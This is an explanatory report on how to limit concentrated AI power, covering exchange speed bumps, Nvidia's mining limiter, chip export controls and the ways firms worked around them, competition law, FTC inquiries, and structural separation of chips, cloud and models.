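Speed matters on stock exchanges because the same share trades in several places. Suppose an investor has an order on one exchange to buy a share at the current market price, and the price falls elsewhere. A trader with faster connections can see the change first and sell to the investor at the old, higher price.

IEX, a US exchange, prevents this by delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but not its own updates to orders that follow the market price. In the example, IEX lowers the investor's price before the fast trader's order arrives.

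Hedge funds and other opponents argued that the delay would make price quotes stale and unreliable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 and treated any delay under a millisecond as too short to matter, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had told the SEC that the delay was an unfair advantage. It later proposed a 350-microsecond delay for one of its own exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*.

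Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied what happened when IEX became an exchange. IEX moved shares over in stages, alphabetically, so Hu could compare shares that had moved with shares that had not. Trading costs fell on average. However, IEX's new status also required other trading venues to take account of its prices, so its access delay may not explain the whole effect.

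Zhu (2022) found that the IEX delay improved overall market quality but that the NYSE's delay of the same length made little difference, perhaps because exchanges differ in which orders they exempt. Other evidence suggests that slower trading does not necessarily harm markets. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites a study in which shares became easier to trade when rain disrupted the microwave links that fast traders use between Chicago and New York.

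IEX's delay is hard to evade because every order has to pass through the exchange's equipment. But the delay affects only that exchange, so traders who dislike it can use others.

An AI system has no single entrance of this kind, but some of the places where it acts do. A court or a government procurement office could delay all automated submissions, regardless of sender or hardware. The delay would have to be far longer than IEX's 350 microseconds, because most proposals for slowing AI are meant to give people time to respond, while IEX's delay removes one machine's advantage over another. An AI system that produces 100 tokens per second takes 10 milliseconds per token, which is already nearly thirty times the IEX delay.

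### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with people who mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned Ethereum by doing large numbers of calculations, which graphics cards did well. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognise Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It also announced a separate product for miners, so the limit helped it sell different chips to each group.

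Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with the RTX 3060 is the closest commercial precedent for a compute throttle built into a chip, but it had several gaps. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* explains that it did not affect existing cards. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* adds that it applied only to Ethereum and currencies with similar methods, so miners could switch to other currencies. They could also buy two limited cards to get the output of one unrestricted card. If nobody limits the number of devices, a speed limit on each device raises the cost of computing power but does not cap the total.

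The limit also failed when Nvidia released a test version of its software that accidentally removed the restriction in some configurations. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that Nvidia withdrew the file, but other websites already had copies. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, released software that it said restored the full mining speed of most limited cards.

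Nvidia dropped the limit in the autumn of 2022, about a month after Ethereum switched to a method that does not need graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. It is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers because of the limit, since the price of Ethereum and the supply of chips were changing at the same time.

Nvidia had an easier task than an AI regulator would have. Ethereum mining used one published method that stayed much the same, so the software had a clear pattern to look for. AI developers change their methods constantly, and permitted and forbidden work can look alike. The two cases are similar in that neither the leaked file nor the released weights of an open-weight model can be recalled.

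### A limit on AI chips for export

In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry publication, the rule covered only chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for calculating speed. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip that did 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 4,800.

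The restrictions applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so a company could comply by going below either one. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which eeNews Europe describes as apparently compatible with the A100 but limited to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. Nvidia had a strong incentive to make these versions because the restrictions put about $400 million of sales a quarter at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

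CSET points out that this was legal. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the altered chips, which performed almost identically to the originals in practice. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* says the rule did restrict supercomputers and other large installations, where chips exchange a great deal of data. But large installations could still be very capable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

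The government changed the test a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It removed the speed of data exchange from the test, so that it now covered any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as an attempt to counter workarounds.

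The new measure prevents companies from avoiding the restriction by dividing one large chip into smaller ones. The A100 scores 4,992 and has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. A chip half the size would score 2,496, well below 4,800, but would still have a density of 6.04. The rule covers chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more, so the half-sized chip would be restricted as well.

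Rhodium Group, a research company, describes another change. Sellers must notify the government before exporting chips to China that fall just below the main thresholds. A company that designs a chip to fall just under a threshold now risks that officials will notice and change the threshold before the company has recovered its costs.

Nvidia adapted again with its next chip for China, the H20, which had a score below 2,400 but could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Running a model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 ran AI copies much better than you would expect from its score. The government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

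Export controls differ from a domestic throttle because they apply to the seller, which only has to make a chip that meets the limits. A ceiling on an owner's total running capacity would count an A800 nearly the same as an A100, so a company would gain little from buying the altered version. But the regulator would need to count memory speed as well as FLOP per second, or it would repeat the mistake that made the H20 attractive.

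### Substitution, lobbying and visibility

Companies and governments usually turned to whatever the rule did not limit. Navies built cruisers, Nvidia changed the feature it could most easily do without, and banks could grow without merging. The spectrum cap is a partial exception because the uncounted frequencies were poor substitutes. A limit on AI is therefore more likely to work if it applies to something developers cannot easily replace. This is a reason to limit the chips that every instance needs rather than the number of instances, since a company can give each instance more work.

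Substitution has also become faster. The naval powers took eight years to limit cruisers, and the US government took one year to restrict the A800, which Nvidia began producing at about the time of the original rule. An AI company could reorganise its instances in an afternoon. To keep up, a legislature would have to let a regulator change the unit of measurement without a new law, but that would also make the limit easier to weaken.

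The American cases suggest this danger is real. The FCC could abolish the spectrum cap by its own vote, and the law required it to reconsider its rules every two years. It kept the cap in 1999 and voted to end it in 2001. States could drop their limits on bank deposits, and many did. The fisheries agency could suspend its limit on boats. Only Congress can repeal the two national 10% limits on banks, and both are still in force. Four examples do not prove a rule, and the bank limits may also have survived because they allow the largest banks to keep growing. Still, a legislature could reduce the risk by letting the regulator tighten a cap on its own but requiring a new law to loosen it.

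Companies' views of a cap tend to depend on their position in the market. The operator that changed its mind about the spectrum cap supported it as a newcomer and opposed it once it was large. An AI developer's support for a share cap may be sincere but not last long after the developer reaches the limit.

Limits last longer when others can see a breach. Battleships, bank mergers and landed fish are all hard to hide, and the limits on them lasted for more than a decade. Nvidia's mining limit depended on software inside private homes and warehouses, and people broke it within weeks. But the spectrum cap ended after eight years even though every licence was on public record. Visibility makes cheating difficult, but it doesn't stop a government from repealing the limit or, as Japan did, leaving the treaty.

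The successful number caps all applied to things that were slow or impossible to reproduce, such as radio frequencies, battleships and halibut. A company can copy an AI model without any visible construction or public record. Nobody can copy chips this way, so they resemble the older cases much more closely. History therefore gives some support to limits on compute, but very little to a cap on the number of copies.

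## Why AI markets concentrate and how competition law is applied to them

Competition law already binds AI companies in the United States and Europe, unlike most caps on copies or compute. But courts and agencies use it to protect competition in particular markets, a narrower aim than preventing concentrated power. How much it can limit concentrated AI power depends partly on why AI markets concentrate.

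### Costs, chips and data

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into a large fixed cost for training it, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for serving each extra customer. A developer pays the training cost once, however many customers it has. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, cost $130 million.

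Suppose training costs a company $1 billion a year and running the model costs $20 a year per user. The company would spend $120 per user if it had 10 million users, and $30 if it had 100 million. Economists call this fall in cost per user an economy of scale. A company with 100 million users could charge each of them $40 a year and make a profit of $1 billion, while a rival with 10 million users that matched its price would lose $80 on each.

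AI models also have economies of scope, because one model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code. A company that has trained a model for one market only has to pay to adapt it for another, while a newcomer also has to pay for the training.

Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on computing for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose customers' payments leave $12 billion a year for training and each developer has to spend $1 billion, so the market can support twelve developers. If the cost per developer triples every year and the money available doubles, the market can support eight after one year, five after two years and three after three years. Korinek and Vipra describe rising training costs as a force towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They add that the market might grow fast enough to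 offset this force, and they don't predict which will happen.

Their account dates from 2024, when most customers used chatbots. AI agents that work for hours use far more computing per customer. If running the model in the example cost $200 per user instead of $20, the smaller company would spend $300 per user and the larger one $210, a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 4. Agents therefore weaken the economies of scale in models, but they make every developer more dependent on chips.

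Chips are scarce and come from few suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Factories that make advanced chips are expensive and highly specialised, so new suppliers are slow to enter the market. A large stock of chips also helps a company hire researchers, who prefer employers with enough computing power for leading work.

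Data probably matters less. Companies that own search engines, email services or video sites have material that others cannot easily get, and 79% of US news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI's web crawler. A popular chatbot also produces data from its users' conversations, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that companies that are behind can benefit more from new data than the leader if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Agranat and Gal (2025) also point out in *Fueling Concentration* that newcomers can buy much of the data they need or generate it artificially.

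### Market tipping and vertical integration

A market tips when one company's lead helps it extend that lead until its rivals give up. Many internet platforms competed at a loss for years before one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, including economies of scale and customers' reluctance to switch. They expect network effects to be weaker than on those platforms, because one person's use of ChatGPT does little for another user.

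Agranat and Gal think network effects could be strong for AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf. An agent that represents a quarter of a shop's customers can threaten to take them all elsewhere. This threat gets it lower prices, which attract more users and make the threat stronger. An agent that represents 20% of torch buyers and 15% of tomato buyers could also threaten to take both groups away from a shop that sells both products. The argument is theoretical, and Agranat and Gal offer no measurements from real markets.

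Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop specific to AI, in which a developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. Anthropic's internal agents already do this kind of research and engineering. Whether the lead grows depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder, which nobody knows.

Vertical integration means one company owns successive stages of a supply chain, such as chips, cloud computing, models and office software. It can concentrate power even where many developers compete. Google designs chips, rents them out and makes its own models, so it could in principle charge a rival developer more or supply it last. A company that sells office software can build in its own model and make rival models harder to use.

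Customers can gain from vertical integration too. If a chip company and a cloud company each add a profit margin, a merged company may add only one and charge less. The merged company also has no reason to fear that an outside supplier will raise prices once the business depends on that supplier's equipment. A competition authority therefore has to weigh these savings against the danger to rivals.

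AI companies often partially integrate through investments and contracts. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's investors, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon among Anthropic's. In October 2024 OpenAI asked new investors not to fund its rivals. Companies have also hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology without acquiring the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff in connection with a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

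### From market share to political power

Korinek and Vipra link market share to political power because AI might do so many kinds of work. In 2023 the market for generative AI was worth about $3 billion in a world economy of $100 trillion. But a model that could do any cognitive task would compete for work in every office and laboratory, and with suitable robots it could do physical work too. The market for AI would then be the whole economy, and a company that dominated AI would dominate everything that depends on it. They call this vision speculative but think governments should prepare for it.

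On this argument, market share is a poor measure of power unless one also knows the market's size. A company with 69% of a $3 billion market has sales of about $2 billion, less than many supermarket chains, while one with 10% of a $10 trillion market has sales of $1 trillion.

Korinek and Vipra say little about how a company's commercial strength would give it control over a government. One possible mechanism comes from the arguments about marginalisation: a state that runs its offices and army on one company's systems can hardly risk a dispute with that company. The company's power would then depend on how quickly the state could change supplier. Two suppliers with incompatible systems might each have more power over their customers than a larger supplier whose customers could leave in a week.

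### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares that US officials also used for mobile operators. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is:

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of the two smallest adds 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, which brings the total to 3,400.

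The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement of US competition law. Under their *Merger Guidelines* (2023), they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. These thresholds first appeared in a draft, which LexBlog describes. Before the 2023 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500. According to Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis?*, the change brought back stricter levels from 1982.

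The merger in the example far exceeds both thresholds. The companies could still try to show that it would not harm competition, and a court does not have to follow the guidelines.

Small takeovers may not trigger the presumption. If the company with 40% buys a start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 80, even if the start-up would have become its main rival. Buying a supplier or distributor does not change the index, because the two companies do not compete.

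The result also depends on which products count as one market. Nvidia's 98% share of data-centre graphics processors would alone contribute over 9,600 points. But developers can also use other kinds of chips, such as Google's. If graphics processors made up only 70% of all AI chips, Nvidia's share would be about 69% and contribute roughly 4,700 points. Both figures are far above the 1,800-point threshold, but in a less concentrated market, how the market is defined could decide the case.

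Links between companies also make concentration hard to measure. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares contribute 2,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But Microsoft's products also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier with 69%, the contribution rises to 4,810 points.

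An index of sales can fail to reflect concentration in compute. Suppose the company with 10% of sales in the first example owns 70% of the four companies' compute, and the others own 10% each. The sales index is still 3,000, but an index of compute is 5,200. The company might use most of its chips for its own research, as Anthropic does with its internal agents, or to run its own business, and neither use counts as sales of AI. A sales index also leaves out open-weight models that developers give away and a government's use of its own chips.

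By the standard used for mergers, worldwide ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than their design. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns 25% of the world's AI compute and that the five largest owners, including Google, hold 71%. If the other four have equal shares and everyone else is small, the concentration index is only about 1,150. The index for a single country could be far higher, and may be more relevant to a government worried about dependence.

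### What ordinary competition law forbids

Competition law forbids three main kinds of behaviour. Companies may not agree with rivals to fix prices or divide customers (collusion). A dominant company may not use its position to shut out competitors, for example by refusing chips to anyone who also buys from a rival. Companies also may not merge if merging would harm competition. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 covers monopolisation and attempted monopolisation. The Clayton Act is the main US law on mergers. European law has similar rules but uses the term "abuse of dominance" instead of "monopolisation".

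Size alone is lawful in the United States. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, the country's largest steelmaker, holding that size is not an offence. In 1966, in *United States v. Grinnell*, it distinguished companies that deliberately acquire or maintain monopoly power from those that grow through a better product, business skill or luck. Agranat and Gal make the same point about AI agents, noting that the law may not prohibit a monopolist's conduct unless that conduct excludes rivals. Some jurisdictions also forbid a dominant company to exploit its customers, but according to Agranat and Gal, those jurisdictions act only in extreme cases.

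A company that trained the best model, bought chips with its profits and won 90% of the market would not break US competition law. The thresholds in the merger guidelines would not apply either, because there would be no merger. The clearest difference between competition law and a share cap on compute is that the cap would restrict such a company.

Competition law also requires harm to competition, which US courts judge mainly by prices, output, quality and innovation. An agency therefore could not block a merger merely because the new company would have too much influence over the government. That influence would matter only indirectly.

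Collusion law is adapting to AI faster than the rules on size. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two US appeal court decisions on software that sets prices for competing sellers. In both, the claim could go ahead if the software pooled competitors' private information, but not if it treated each client's data separately. A thousand instances of one model could therefore set prices for a thousand rival shops without breaking the law, as long as they shared nothing, even if they all arrived at the same high price. In Europe, officials do not need to prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough.

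Competitors also cannot be sure which forms of cooperation are lawful. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidance on the subject at the end of the Biden administration and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits to AI development, but the FTC's chairman has questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

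### What the FTC found and what its chairman thinks

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. In return, the cloud companies received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier.

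The developers also promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that must spend $4 billion of it on that company's cloud services. The cloud company gets most of its cash back as revenue and also owns part of the developer. It still pays for the chips and electricity, but it risks much less than $5 billion. A cloud competitor without billions to invest cannot make the same offer.

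The FTC's staff warned that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to chips and that their partners might find it expensive to leave. The cloud companies also learn confidential details about their partners' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products. The staff described the terms of only three partnerships and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

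In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the study but objected to its chapter on possible effects. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, considered the study too quick and narrow to support predictions, and told readers to skip that chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not apply to the contract terms, which the staff took from the companies' own documents. He also wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC should make sure those companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge.

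By August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission chairman was more worried about AI developers' suppliers than about the developers themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases. He saw the main risk in chips, power and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze developers or a company could buy its way into control. Asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he declined to give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

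New releases show that developers are competing for customers now, but they are weaker evidence of how many will still be able to pay for the next generation of models. Korinek and Vipra's figures show that the most advanced models are getting more expensive to build. Ferguson's point about falling costs can still be true, because matching an old model gets cheaper every year, but it doesn't show that developers will be able to afford to build a leading one.

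### Investigations at the end of 2026

In *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) reviewed the American and European investigations on 1 December 2026. Most of the details about Nvidia come from two unnamed people in a Reuters report, which NDTV published as *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The table also includes reported scrutiny of Microsoft, mentioned in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026).

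| Company | Authority | What officials are examining | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | FTC | Whether it exploits its control of processor designs while competing in data-centre chips | Reported investigation |
| Microsoft | FTC | Its AI and cloud practices | Reported scrutiny |
| Nvidia (sales) | DOJ | Whether it offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors | Inquiry since the Biden administration |
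| Nvidia and Hugging Face | DOJ, with scrutiny in Europe | Whether Nvidia would control an important channel for distributing AI | Deal due to close in the first half of 2027 |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | An EU court | Whether the EU could review a takeover below its usual size threshold | Ruling due in December 2026 |

None of these inquiries had established any wrongdoing. Nearly all of them concern chips or the software and services around them, which fits Ferguson's view of where the risk lies. They also concern vertical integration more than tipping. For example, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion and has promised to keep supporting other companies' chips. The fear is that Nvidia might gradually make the platform work best with its own chips.

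A company can extend its position without an ordinary merger. In 2025, for example, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its engineers. If Nvidia then gave more of its scarce chips to customers who also bought Groq processors, it would be using its strength in one market to gain strength in another. Customers short of chips might agree to this even if they preferred a rival's processor.

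The EU can miss takeovers of important young companies because it normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. Many developers depend on Hugging Face, but its annual revenue is only about $150 million worldwide. A sales threshold doesn't measure that dependence, just as an index of sales doesn't measure compute. The EU did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up also below the threshold. Nvidia went to court over the review, and the judgment could affect how many such deals the EU can examine.

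Europe is also revising its merger guidelines. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026), the draft of April 2026 gives more recognition to the benefits of scale, innovation and global competitiveness. The legal test is still whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, but the draft might make it easier for two European AI companies to argue that they have to merge to catch up with American ones.

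### Fierce competition or a coming shake-out

Those who see a healthy market can point to how quickly it has changed. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as having a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular user ranking, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of being founded. Users preferred the top model to the fourth-placed one only about 58% of the time. Several of the models that beat GPT-4 were free to download. Such open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, because customers who find the price too high can rent chips and run a free model instead.

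The lead among model developers changed often, which is good evidence that no developer's lead had become entrenched. This evidence does not extend to chips, where Nvidia supplied all the leading developers throughout.

Sharma argues that ownership links make the competition weaker than it looks. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion. If Microsoft receives 27% of OpenAI's profits, each time it takes away a customer who would have earned OpenAI $100 in profit, it loses $27 through its stake. It still gains from competing, but less than an independent company would. Sharma also cites internal emails from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. In one, Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon's cloud and share a major innovation with competitors. This suggests Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business.

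The merger guidelines cover minority stakes, so the agencies could act on this evidence. The leader has changed often, which is hard to reconcile with Sharma's stronger claim that such links create only an appearance of competition. Anthropic's two largest technology-company backers also compete with each other, which should give Anthropic more room to bargain than it would have with a single investor.

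Low prices are consistent with both readings. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 leading developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. Customers benefit, but developers still need money for training. If investors stop providing it, some developers will fail, and the survivors could raise their prices, as internet platforms did. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the one in railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

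Under US law, the agencies may accept an otherwise illegal takeover of this kind if one company is about to fail, could not recover through bankruptcy and has looked in vain for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes how the FTC applied this rule in 2026 to a struggling hospital in Ohio. The hospital wanted to sell itself to a large local competitor, but FTC staff pressed it to search more widely, and it joined a hospital group from outside the area. The FTC's leaders warned that "financial distress is not a blank check", according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

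The same search might fail for an AI developer that owed tens of billions of dollars for chips and data centres, because few companies except its largest rivals and suppliers could take on those debts. A cloud company that had invested in the developer would have an advantage over other bidders, because it would already know the developer's finances and technology. The agencies could accept the takeover if no buyer came forward who would do less harm to competition.

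## Separation, access duties and break-ups

Competition authorities usually act only when companies plan to merge or there is evidence of an offence. A legislature could instead decide in advance which businesses one company may own and which customers it must serve. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for such rules, taking most of their tools from the regulation of railways, telephones and other utilities.

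Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Almost anyone can start an application company, but it will depend on a few large suppliers. They argue that these suppliers could overcharge customers, copy their products and use the profits to gain political influence.

### Why not wait for a court case

US courts have made several useful antitrust claims hard to win. A rival that sues a company for selling below cost to drive it out has to show that the company could later recover its losses. Claims for access to a competitor's equipment are nearly as hard to win. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that AT&T charged other internet providers a high price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with them at all.

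Court cases also take years and deal with one company at a time. Rivals may have closed before a case ends. Developers may not want to sue a supplier whose chips they still need.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI products change quickly but the supply chain beneath them does not, in answer to the common objection that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Later figures support this for cloud computing. The three companies they named as dominant in 2024 still had 63% of the world cloud market in early 2026 (Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%), according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The leading model developer has changed much more often, so the case for setting rules in advance is stronger for cloud computing than for models.

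### Separating chips, cloud and models

Structural separation bars a firm from owning businesses at two levels of the same supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman think it would be most useful for separating cloud computing from everything built on it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own.

Suppose a cloud company earns $1 of profit for each hour it rents a chip to a rival developer. If it refuses, half of the rival's work moves to the cloud company's own model, where an hour's work earns $3. Refusing costs the company $1 per hour and brings in $1.50. A cloud company without a model would lose the $1 and gain nothing, so it would keep renting.

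A separation rule is fairly easy to enforce because the regulator only has to know which businesses a company owns, not why one customer waited longer than another for chips. The rule would reduce the power of companies that work at several levels, but it would do little about a leading developer that rents all its chips, or about a government's own AI systems.

The main drawback of separation is losing the savings from working together. Google designs chips and models in one company, so its engineers can adapt each to the other. After a separation, they would have to coordinate this work through contracts. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might leave chips and cloud computing together and separate both from models.

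The rule could also backfire if a company that had to give up either its rental business or its models chose to stop renting and keep all its chips for itself. If Google did this with its quarter of the world's AI compute, developers such as Anthropic would lose a major supplier. A legislature could prevent this by specifying which business the company must sell, or by requiring the largest chip owners to offer part of their capacity to outsiders.

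In 1906 the United States Congress imposed a form of structural separation on railways by barring them from carrying goods that they had produced or owned, except timber. The main targets were Pennsylvania railways that owned coal mines and also carried coal for competing mines. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the ban as covering goods from any company in which a railway had a stake, but in 1909 the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself give a railway an interest in the coal. A railway could also comply by selling its coal before carrying it.

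The government later won cases against railways that ran their coal companies as if they were departments. In 1920, fourteen years after Congress passed the ban, the Court ordered the Reading group's railways and coal companies to become independent of each other. These cases are more useful for drafting a rule than for judging its economic effects, because they do not show whether coal became cheaper or independent mines did better.

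The 1909 decision is a warning for AI because cloud companies hold shares in developers and rights to their revenue. A law that only barred a cloud company from owning a model would not affect Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI. The law would also need to set a maximum stake and include rules for revenue rights and exclusive supply contracts.

### Equal terms for every customer

A milder rule would let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers like its own divisions. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that cloud companies should accept all customers and publish uniform prices. Chip designers and factories could have a similar duty while chips are scarce. That duty would bar Nvidia from reserving more chips for customers who also buy its networking equipment.

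Equal prices may not be enough to protect rivals. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a cloud company $2 to provide. It charges everyone $5, including its own model division, and the division sells the results for $4. The division loses $1, but the cloud business makes $3 on the same hour, so the company as a whole gains $2. A rival developer that pays $5 and matches the $4 price loses $1. The internet providers complained of a similar squeeze in the 2009 AT&T case.

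A regulator could prevent the squeeze by setting the price of chip time. If it chose $2.50, a rival could sell at $4 and make a profit. But the regulator would need to know the company's costs, and if it set the price too low, nobody would build the next data centre.

Equal treatment is also hard to apply during a shortage. If customers order 200,000 chips and the company has 100,000, it could give everyone half their order, but customers would soon learn to order twice what they need. The company could allocate chips by past use instead, but that would favour customers who were already large.

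Narechania and Sitaraman consider an equal-terms rule second-best if a legislature adopts it alone, because regulators would have to detect unfair treatment and customers might be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. They recommend combining the rule with separation, which would not be enough by itself because a cloud company with no models of its own could still favour some customers.

They credit a combination of this kind with the rapid growth of internet applications, because the companies that carried the traffic had to keep their networks open to others. This is plausible, but they give no estimate of how much of the growth came from the rules. Published prices also have a drawback in a market with three large suppliers, because each can see what the others charge and match it.

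### Interoperability and switching

Customers have more power if they can leave. Telephone regulators required each company to connect calls from the others, so a new company with a thousand customers could still offer them calls to everyone. Regulators also let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies.

In AI, a common interface could let a developer switch an application from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting it. Users could also take their chat history with them. Rules requiring this would reduce the power of any supplier whose customers find it hard to leave, as a government would if it ran its offices on one company's models.

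However, a standard can discourage new designs. In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Meyers and Bourreau (2025) therefore prefer that the industry develop tools for moving chat history by agreement. They think companies are more likely to agree now, before one of them becomes dominant and has a lot to lose.

Cloud companies have also charged customers for taking data away. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, a customer would pay $50,000 to move a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data, but only $50 to move a one-terabyte model. Software can be a bigger obstacle than the fee. Meyers and Bourreau report that the European Commission found that customers who leave Nvidia have to rewrite programs and retrain staff.

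They also review research on what happens if a government bans these fees. Gans and colleagues expect cloud companies to raise other prices, which would hurt customers who rarely move data. Biglaiser and colleagues model a market with one dominant cloud company. In their model, customers gain from a ban if other switching costs are not too high, but the dominant company loses more than customers gain. A legislature concerned about concentrated power might accept that loss.

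Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a more ambitious rule for data, in which competitors would train a shared model. Each would keep its own data and contribute only the improvements learned from it, a method called federated learning. This would help companies with little data, but it could leave many companies dependent on one model and on whoever maintained it.

### Publicly owned and cooperative computing

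A government could build its own AI data centres and rent them out, giving researchers and small companies an alternative if the large cloud companies raised prices or refused to serve them. In 2023 Japan was planning a public supercomputer for AI companies, and US officials had proposed a National AI Research Resource.

Scale is the main difficulty. Meyers and Bourreau give the price of an Nvidia H100 as up to $40,000. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, and would make up about 0.6% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. The government would have to keep buying chips to maintain that share. A government cloud of this size could support a lot of university research but would hardly affect what Amazon charges its largest customers.

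Narechania and Sitaraman themselves expect only a marginal increase in competition. As evidence that public and private services can improve each other, they cite a study of rubbish collection in Minneapolis, where the city's own service became more efficient after private collectors began to compete with it. For AI, though, the more important question is whether a small public service can put competitive pressure on very large private ones.

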